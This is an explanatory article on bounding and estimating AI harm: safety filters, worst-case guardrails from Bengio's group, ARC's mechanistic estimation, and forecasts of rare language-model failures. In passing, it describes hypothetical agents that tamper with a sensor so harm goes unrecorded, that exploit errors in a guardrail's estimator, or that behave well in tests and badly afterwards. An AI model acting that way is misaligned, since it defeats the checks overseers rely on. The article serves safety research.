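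They say the method has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong. The filter can't prevent an outcome that the world model can't predict, so the training data has to include some failures.

Gaps in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When a simulated car's training data contained no right turns, the filter treated every state from which only a right turn could save the car as unsafe. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a model used outside its training data wrongly predicted that the robot would jump from danger to safety. The encoder can also lose information. If a safe state and an unsafe one have the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026)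 explains.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes learning world models whose abstraction error researchers can measure, so that a verifier can account for it. That would turn a learned prediction into something closer to a bound, provided the measurement also holds in new situations.

### From a wrong prediction to an unsafe action

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 163 works on how errors in world models lead to harm. In its hypothetical example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path. The planner chooses that path, and a delay in carrying out the command leaves too little time to stop. The recording of what happened may then become training data, which can make an error permanent.

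Only some errors change a decision that matters for safety, such as which plans count as feasible or which one ranks first. The survey calls these errors decision-critical. A model can get the wallpaper wrong without consequence, but a small error in the position of a wall may cause a collision. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors, and one work in the survey found that better one-step predictions don't always lead to better control. Few studies trace a prediction all the way to its consequences.

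Errors also accumulate, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. Planning makes this worse, since a planner looks for the plan with the best predicted result and so tends to find plans whose results the model overestimates.

Suppose a model is right about 990 of 1,000 possible plans and predicts a wonderful result for the other ten, which would all end in a crash. A test on randomly chosen plans would put its error rate at about 1%. But a planner that always takes the best-looking plan would choose one of the ten every time. The ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula therefore has to hold for the actions the planner selects, and testing the model on random actions can't establish that.

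## Taking the worst case over all plausible models

One way to protect against a planner that exploits its world model's mistakes is to keep several models and allow an action only if it is acceptable under every one. If one of the models is right, the action is also acceptable in the real world, even if nobody knows which model that is. This gives a bound instead of a prediction, but only if the right model is in the set.

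### Probabilities with a range

Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to represent Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a single probability to an outcome. A common tool for this is imprecise probability, which uses a set of probabilities instead of one.

An urn holds 100 balls, of which 30 are red and 70 are blue or green in an unknown mix. The probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 0.7, and nobody knows enough to justify a single figure of 0.35. If drawing blue represents an accident, a safety case has to use 0.7.

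The set contains more information than the separate ranges. Blue and green can each have a probability of up to 0.7, but the probability of drawing one or the other is exactly 0.7, not the 1.4 given by adding the two upper limits. A calculation that keeps only the ranges loses this connection, as interval arithmetic does when two terms depend on the same x.

### People as a set of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues would use a nondeterministic model of each person, which lists possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. They doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

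*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats such a model as a game. The AI picks the action that leaves the largest safety margin, and an imaginary opponent picks the most damaging human response in the set. The recursion is the same as for the braking cart, with a person in place of the slippery floor. In the paper's example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot just recommends a bowl, the opponent has the child put a metal one in the microwave, so the chatbot has to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

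A safety filter of this kind provably avoids failure whatever the AI's main program proposes. The proof assumes that the filter's fallback actions are safe from the starting point and that the person's behaviour stays inside the set.

The designer decides how large the set is. If it includes everything a person could do, the child may use the metal bowl despite the warning, and no advice about microwaves is safe. Bajcsy and Fisac would let designers exclude reckless behaviour, such as knowingly taking a harmful action, but the guarantee doesn't cover a user who behaves that way.

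For aircraft, engineers can limit the set with maximum values for thrust and angle of attack. Conversation has no such limits, so Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a language model to generate possible human responses. That list can omit the response that matters, and the bound would then be only a prediction. The filter also uses the chatbot's internal state to determine whether a failure has occurred, so the proof doesn't cover a hurtful remark whose effect isn't reflected in that state.

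### A worst case over two minutes

A Markov decision process is a model with states, actions and, for each action in each state, the probabilities of the possible next states. An interval Markov decision process gives only a lower and an upper limit for each of these probabilities. As *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) explains, it therefore represents a set of ordinary Markov decision processes that differ only in their probabilities.

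Suppose the tank is at a middle level and has to get through two more minutes without overflowing. The operator can use pump A, which has years of records, or pump B, which has few. From the middle level, the probabilities for the next minute are:

| Next level | Pump A | Pump B |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.38 to 0.46 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Overflow | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0 to 0.10 |

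A low tank can't overflow within a minute. The operator's best guess for the chance of overflow is 3% with pump A and 1% with pump B, so a single best-guess model would favour pump B. The worst-case calculation works backwards from the end:

1. With one minute left, the worst chance of overflow from the middle level is 0.04 with pump A and 0.10 with pump B. The operator would use pump A, so the middle level has a value of 0.04.
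2. With two minutes left, set pump A's probabilities to their lower limits, which are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.02. They add up to 0.90, which leaves 0.10 to assign.
3. Assign it to the worst outcome first. Overflow takes 0.02 and reaches its limit of 0.04. The middle level takes the other 0.08 and reaches 0.46.
4. The worst chance of overflow with pump A is 0.04 + 0.46 × 0.04, or about 0.058.
5. The same steps for pump B give 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.04, or 0.112, so the operator should use pump A.

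If the true probabilities lie within the limits, using pump A for both minutes leads to an overflow at most 5.8% of the time.

For longer problems, a program repeats these steps many times. The version in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) alternates between finding the best actions for fixed probabilities and the worst probabilities for fixed actions until the values settle. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) keeps a lower and an upper value for each state.

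Researchers call the imaginary opponent that picks the probabilities "nature". Nature usually chooses separately for every state and action, which *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (2022) calls the rectangular property. This simplifies the computation but can make the bound loose, because nature may combine worst cases that never occur together in a real pump. The limits also need evidence. If each comes from test data at 95% confidence, the 5.8% is only as certain as it is that all the limits hold at once.

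### The most harmful theory that still fits

An interval model treats every value in a range alike, but evidence usually favours some models over others. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use the evidence to decide which models to include when taking the worst case.

The approach can be illustrated with a committee of experts, each with a different theory of the world. One of the theories is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, a lone member with a correct warning can be outvoted. If it acts on the most alarming forecast, the true probability of harm can't be higher than that forecast. But some theories deserve less attention than others, so the committee should also consider how plausible each one is.

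Plausibility here means the posterior, the probability of a theory after seeing the data. It is proportional to the theory's prior, its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability that the theory gave to the data. Suppose an AI proposes a drug for a patient, and three theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is safe | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
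| It has a rare side effect | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| It reacts with the patient's other medicine | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.036, the average probability of harm. A guardrail that uses this average and blocks actions above 5% would allow the drug, even though the true probability is 60% if the reaction theory is right. Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that calculates an upper bound for each proposed action while the system runs.

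### The bound for independent data

If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, the bound is the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product. Here that is the reaction theory, so the bound is 0.6.

The bound is the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough independent data, the true probability of harm never exceeds this bound. By then the true theory has the highest posterior, so the chosen theory's posterior is no higher. Since the chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, its probability of harm must be at least as high.

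The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and with too little data the bound can be wrong. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.6, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.94 and a harm probability of 0.1. The false theory has the larger product of posterior and harm probability (0.094 against 0.006), so the rule gives a bound of 0.1 when the true harm probability is 0.6.

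It takes a lot of data to distinguish theories that disagree only about rare events. Suppose the true accident rate is one in a million uses, and a rival theory predicts one in 100,000. By the paper's formula for the average growth of evidence, it takes about 450,000 uses for the evidence to favour the true rate by a factor of 20.

### The bound for changing data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent, and the true theory may never get the highest posterior. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result, that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior, where δ is the allowed chance of error. With a prior of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, the posterior has at least a 95% chance of never falling below 0.005.

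This is because 1 divided by the true theory's posterior doesn't rise on average from one observation to the next when the data come from the true theory. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. The chance that such a share ever reaches 20 times its starting price is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise buying it and selling at that price would make money on average. So the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of the prior.

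This floor is about as high as it can be in general. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and gives the first observation a 5% chance, while its only rival gives it a 100% chance. If the observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to 0.0055 and stays there, because the two theories agree about everything afterwards.

### Which theories count as plausible

The floor leads to a rule for choosing the theories, with a cut-off called α:

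1. Rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest.
2. For each theory, add its posterior to the posteriors of all the theories above it.
3. Keep the theory if its own posterior is at least α times that total.
4. Use the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain.

| Theory | Posterior | Running total | Needed if α = 0.1 | Needed if α = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.028 |
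| Side effect | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Reaction | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

A cut-off of 0.1 drops the reaction theory and gives a worst case of 0.02, which is less cautious than the plain average of 0.036. A cut-off of 0.04 keeps the theory and gives a worst case of 0.6.

The theorem requires α to be below δ times the prior on the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. The rule keeps any theory with a posterior of at least α, because the running total never exceeds 1. The true theory's posterior stays above α unless the data are very misleading, which happens with probability at most δ. If α is higher, less misleading data can remove the true theory, and the maximum over the remaining theories may then be below the true probability of harm.

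If each of the three theories started with a prior of one third, a cut-off α of 0.1 gives less than 70% confidence, and 0.04 gives less than 88%. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.0033. In practice, nobody knows the prior on the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true.

Bengio and colleagues also give a version without a cut-off, which divides the largest product by δ times the prior on the true theory. For the drug, with a δ of 5%, this gives a bound of 1.8, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

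### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, with unknown rewards. Their bandit has 10 arms, and an episode lasts at most 25 steps. Each arm has 10 visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn a point. An arm's reward is its number of points plus random noise. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory with the same prior, and there are few enough of them that a computer can calculate the posteriors exactly.

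If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent favours arms with high expected rewards, which are also the dangerous ones. This imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion is above a limit, and the episode also ends if it blocks all of them. The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, using several limits:

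| Estimate the guardrail uses | Result |
|---|---|
| The true chance, which a real guardrail couldn't know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| The average over all theories | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones, and generally less reward than with the true chance |
| The theory with the largest product | Very cautious, although the data break its assumption of independence |
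| The worst theory that passes the cut-off α | Depends strongly on α |

With α close to 0, the worst-case guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. The extra risk increased reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.1 the agent eventually died too early to collect it. Between these extremes, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward.

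The deaths at a limit of 0.1 show the difference between bounding one action and bounding a whole episode. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is 93%. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a limit of about 0.0004 per action.

The theorem applies only to very small cut-offs here. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so a δ of 5% requires an α below 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 1/1,024. In a separate test with random actions, a large α gave a worst-case estimate at or above the true chance much more often than the theorem required. However, this good overall record came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true chance of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

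So the experiment gives little practical reason to prefer the worst case to an average. The worst case has the advantage of a guarantee, but the guarantee requires cut-offs so low that the guardrail blocks nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, because some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to the agent.

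### When every theory is wrong

The true theory must have a positive prior, and Bengio and colleagues show what can happen if it doesn't. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with positive priors are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it does so 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over an endless run of tosses, the posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

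They reply that, with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. But "closest" refers to how well a theory predicts the data as a whole. A theory can predict ordinary days very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster, in which case the bound is wrong too.

A broader prior is more likely to include the true theory. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics or computer code, and gives shorter ones more weight. Every known scientific model should be expressible in this way.

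But such a prior gives each theory very little weight. If every extra bit of length halves the prior, a 100-bit theory has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰. A δ of 5% then requires a cut-off below about 4 × 10⁻³², which would let in an enormous number of strange theories. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

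### Whether anyone can compute the posteriors

A computer can check 1,024 theories one by one, but not every theory of how a drug or an economy works. Bengio and colleagues propose to train a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and to use similar methods to search for a plausible theory that predicts harm. Finding all the theories that pass the cut-off is much harder than just estimating the posteriors.

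In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that such estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no extra data, so safety could improve as AI gets more powerful. But at any given time the guardrail has only the estimate, and a small error in it can greatly change the bound. If the network estimates the reaction theory's probability as 0.03 instead of 0.05, a cut-off of 0.04 excludes the theory and the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.02. An agent might also learn to propose actions on which the network makes this kind of mistake. Bengio and colleagues leave correcting for such errors as an open problem.

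The estimates also need to be consistent with each other. A model's estimates are inconsistent if it puts the drug's risk at 1% when asked directly but gives the three theories the probabilities in the table, which imply a risk of 3.6%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether frontier language models avoid such inconsistencies without special training. It cites earlier evidence that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

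### When the record of harm is wrong

The guardrail learns about harm from records, which can be wrong. Suppose one theory predicts when the tank overflows and another predicts when the sensor reports an overflow. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If somebody covers the sensor, the data favour the wrong theory, the one about the sensor.

An agent could exploit this by covering the sensor and then overfilling the tank. Bengio and colleagues reply that, with a small enough cut-off, both theories will very probably remain in the plausible set until the record first fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the worst-case guardrail can block the first attempt, whereas averaging over the theories would give that prediction of harm only partial weight. This protection may end after a first failure, because the misleading data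 can then push the true theory out of the set.

The approach also requires a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that one exists, possibly in ordinary language, and treat its possible meanings as further uncertainty about which theory is right. Taking the worst case then covers the strictest plausible reading. They have not worked out how to turn such a definition into something whose probability a computer can estimate.

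### From the worst case back to an average

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper from Bengio's organisation LawZero, bases its guardrail on the predictor's own estimate of harm, which approximates the average over the posterior rather than the maximum over theories. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it gives none, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. If the patient in the drug example has a 0.1% risk of harm without the drug, giving it multiplies the odds of harm by about 37 under the 3.6% average, and by about 1,500 under the reaction theory alone.

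This guarantee is relative to the posterior, which may differ from the truth. The paper leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the real hazards. It also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data, even though the worst-case rule was meant to cover those mistakes.

Its main theorem limits something else, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm too much. The limit is the product of two numbers:

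- the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar overall error
- the most that training can multiply that share

The paper argues that the share of predictors allowing serious harm is tiny because such harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In its example, for a mental-health chatbot to harm 100 users, the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this figure illustrative, since one predictor's mistakes need not be independent, and a single systematic blind spot could cause all 10,000.

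The case for a small multiplier is that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. The paper acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either number in practice, so a safety case can't yet state the resulting limit. The safety case also has to assume that many individually acceptable answers don't add up to an unacceptable risk over the whole deployment.

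## Estimating instead of bounding

A guardrail that takes the worst case over every plausible theory blocks nearly everything, and worst-case proofs about neural networks have a similar weakness. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, thinks proofs about large networks are unworkable in the long run. It wants to replace them with mechanistic estimates, which are best guesses that an algorithm computes from a network's weights. These estimates have no guaranteed error limit and change when someone points out something the algorithm missed.

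### How worst cases add up

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including those that have nothing to do with how the network solves its task.

Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each add an error of +0.01 or −0.01 to a score. If all the errors have the same sign, they total 100. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is almost always between −3 and 3. A proof has to use 100 as its bound unless someone proves that the errors cancel. With a million parts, the worst case is 10,000, while unrelated signs give a total within about 30, so the gap widens as the network grows.

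Proving that the signs don't line up is hard because it means proving that there is no pattern. One of the centre's examples is the digits of π. The obvious guess is that a tenth of them are zeros, but a proof must rule out every pattern that could make this false.

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks already guess this way. If one neuron detects curves and feeds into a later neuron that also detects curves, they conclude that the first helps the second. A proof would also have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. The researchers assume that none does until somebody finds one. The centre wants to turn that habit into a method.

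### Proofs about a network that picks the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* tests how far understanding a network can shorten a proof about its performance. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, small versions of the kind of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average.

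The networks' attention mechanism, which determines how much each input counts, gives a number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one. The networks then copy whichever number has the most weight.

The researchers devised 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
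|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also bound parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A sub-cubic proof with a crude approximation of one minor part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million. The cubic proof checks far fewer because of a theorem about this design. By this theorem, a network that is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers is also right on the original four. The proof then has at most 64³ combinations to check, or about 262,000, with a little extra work for each.

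The sub-cubic proofs save more work by taking the worst value of each part separately. This can loosen the bound, because one part may be at its worst when the last number is 5 and another when it is 60, and no input has both. Interval arithmetic loses precision in the same way when a variable appears twice in an expression. The averaging trick moves the predictable share of one part into the other before taking the worst cases, which recovers about half of the guarantee.

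All of these guarantees are true, but a guarantee of 70% is not much use for a network that is right 99.9% of the time. The main obstacle is what the researchers call compounding structureless errors. A single simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes almost all of the attention mechanism. But the mechanism is a product of several matrices. If a proof simplifies each matrix separately and assumes that the small errors combine in the worst way, the bound on the total error is orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee becomes trivial. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

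### Assuming no structure until somebody finds some

The Alignment Research Center estimated the accuracy of the same kind of network with a method that roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are, but they can be too high, which a valid guarantee can't be.

The principle behind this is the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. The centre illustrates it with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight yes-or-no inputs. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, and the task is to explain why:

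| What somebody has noticed | Estimated chance of TRUE | Total surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 75% | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 78.1% | 107.17 bits |
| One half always gives the opposite of the other | 100% | 23 bits |

The surprise has two parts: the length of the explanation and how unlikely the result still is given that explanation. An explanation that only notes the OR gate is 1 bit long and leaves about 106 bits unexplained, while the full explanation is 23 bits long and leaves none.

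Each estimate was reasonable given what people had noticed, but all except the last were wrong. The 106 unexplained bits show that something is missing only to someone who already knows that the circuit always outputs TRUE. A developer who estimates the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened has no known answer to check the estimate against.

### Counting prime factors

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* builds an estimate from scratch. Take the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, which is about a billion. A number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. To estimate the average score:

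1. Presume that +1 and −1 are equally common, which gives a starting estimate of 0.
2. Presume that the score of one number reveals nothing about the score of another.
3. Work out as many scores as time allows, add them up and divide by 2³⁰.

The scores of the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to −4. Treating those 20 as representative would give an average of −4/20, or −0.2. The mechanistic estimate is −4/2³⁰, or about −0.000000004, because the other billion numbers keep their presumed average of zero.

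According to the essay, mathematicians have proved that the two scores are equally common, and independence would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. Strictly, the hypothesis limits how fast the total can grow and doesn't show that individual scores are unrelated, but this estimate is of the total. The estimator can presume equal frequency and independence without a proof of either.

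The estimate can fail badly if a presumption is false. Suppose the list contains the squares of those numbers instead. Every square scores +1, because each prime factor occurs an even number of times. Someone who hasn't noticed that the numbers are squares would still start from an estimate of zero. After checking 20 of them and finding +1 each time, they would estimate the average as 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. The true average is 1, as a random sample would have suggested immediately. To correct the estimate, somebody has to point out that the numbers are squares.

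The centre's rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Refusing to learn from 20 identical results looks perverse here, but the centre has in mind an AI that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. It also conjectures that whenever an estimate of this kind is far off, there is a structural reason for the error that someone could give the estimator as advice.

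### The matching sampling principle

In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, this idea becomes a target that researchers can test. The matching sampling principle is a conjecture with three parts:

- For every type of network, there is a mechanistic estimator.
- For every particular network of that type, there is an explanation of its structure that is at most a fixed multiple of the length of its weights.
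- Given that explanation, the estimator's average squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with about the same computing time.

The explanation can be as hard for people to understand as the network itself, since only the estimator has to use it. The principle requires good estimates for questions chosen at random from many, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer. "Mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

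The centre hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on networks with a lot of structure. In its example, a detector classes an output as catastrophic if three conditions all hold, and each condition holds one time in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Confirming that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

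The estimate is this low only because it assumes the three conditions are independent. If one cause can trigger all three, the true chance could be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A bound of one in a million needs no such assumption, because the three conditions can't hold together more often than any one of them does.

### Passing a distribution through a network

The centre's main method is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first-order ones are averages, and the second-order ones describe how much values vary and how they vary together. The higher-order ones measure departures from a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method has four steps:

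1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs.
2. Work out what the weights do to them. Weighted sums follow exact rules.
3. Work out approximately what ReLU does to them, using a series that stops at a chosen order.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the output, and read off its average.

Suppose a neuron computes 3x − 4y, where x and y are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The result has mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, which gives an estimate of 5/√(2π), or about 2, for the neuron's average output after ReLU. Interval arithmetic has to cover the worst input, so it would give a range of 0 to 21 for the same neuron with both inputs limited to between −3 and 3.

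The estimate is exact for this neuron. In later layers, the values no longer follow a bell curve, so the method needs higher cumulants to stay accurate.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Multilayer perceptrons are basic networks in which every neuron feeds into every neuron of the next layer. The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of roughly the network's width, once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

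In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. Whether any mechanistic method can match sampling in very deep networks is an open problem.

The results on rare events matter more for a safety case. Wu and colleagues changed the last step to output 1 only if a value exceeded 3, and estimated how often this would happen. They allowed about as much computation as 5,695 test runs. For events rarer than one in 5,695, sampling with that much computation is less accurate than guessing zero. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of less than 30% even for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000.

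These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the current code is often slower than sampling.

### From random networks to trained ones

A network with random weights does nothing useful, but every network starts out random, so the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would update the estimator's advice after each step of training. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an estimator that tracks only the low-order ones would miss them.

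If this worked, developers could train a model to lower the estimated chance of a catastrophe. Ordinary training relies on examples, which may not include a very rare disaster, but an estimate could reveal the risk without one. Wu and colleagues showed on a small scale that training against an estimate is possible. They used this method to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide, though it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

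Nobody has yet done the inductive step. According to the Alignment Research Center, its researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial problem about identifying structure. The same essay says that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

### Extrapolating from the ten worst queries

Researchers can also estimate rare behaviour without understanding the network. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tests a model on a few hundred queries and predicts the worst result among up to about a thousand times as many.

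Counting failures isn't enough for this, because there may not be any. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that fails one time in 10,000 looks harmless in a single test, but it is closer to failing than one that fails one time in a billion. The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
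2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of those shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the line passes through 0.03% for the worst query in 100 and 1.8% for the worst in 1,000. The values of −ln p are then 8 and 4, so ten times as many queries halve it. Extending the line gives:

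| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values approximately follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the values have. One type, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that shrinks exponentially, which appears as a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues chose it by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The theory doesn't prove that a particular model's scores have this kind of tail, or that the ten highest of a few hundred scores are far enough into the tail for the approximation to hold.

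### How far off the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. In most tests, the behaviour they looked for was the model writing one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate the chance of that from the model's probabilities without sampling.

The forecasts of the worst query were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. A simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250.

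The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

The results were better in a more realistic test, in which the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by about 17 percentage points on average. In three quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%.

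Like the bounds from samples, the forecasts assume that queries after release come from the same source as the test queries.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

Estimating a failure rate by sampling whole answers takes many samples when failures are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce that number with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for the difference in probability between the two versions. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer one time in 10 and the real model gives it one time in 100,000, each occurrence in the sample counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

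This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. The estimate is right on average, but a limited sample can miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces.

The estimated risk depended heavily on wording. When another model rephrased one query about demeaning people, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk when the same request is worded differently. But Angell and colleagues found that estimates for 30% of a large set of rephrased queries predicted the worst risks among the other 70%.

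Their method needs the model's weights, but the one Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* needs only its answers. To study uselessly long answers, they find the prompts that produce the longest ones, generate similar prompts, and repeat with a higher length threshold each time. If a tenth of the prompts at each of three stages pass the threshold, the estimated probability of an answer longer than the final threshold is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

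To get realistic prompts, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues have a new model answer real conversations from an earlier release (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They used about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. However, Eshra and colleagues point out that this method also loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough.

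### Whether an estimate can support a safety claim

Suppose a safety case requires the chance of a catastrophe to be less than one in 10 million, and an estimator puts it at one in a billion. The estimate is well below the limit, but nothing limits how wrong it could be. If there is even a 1% chance that the estimator has missed something and the true figure is one in 1,000, the overall chance of a catastrophe is about one in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong.

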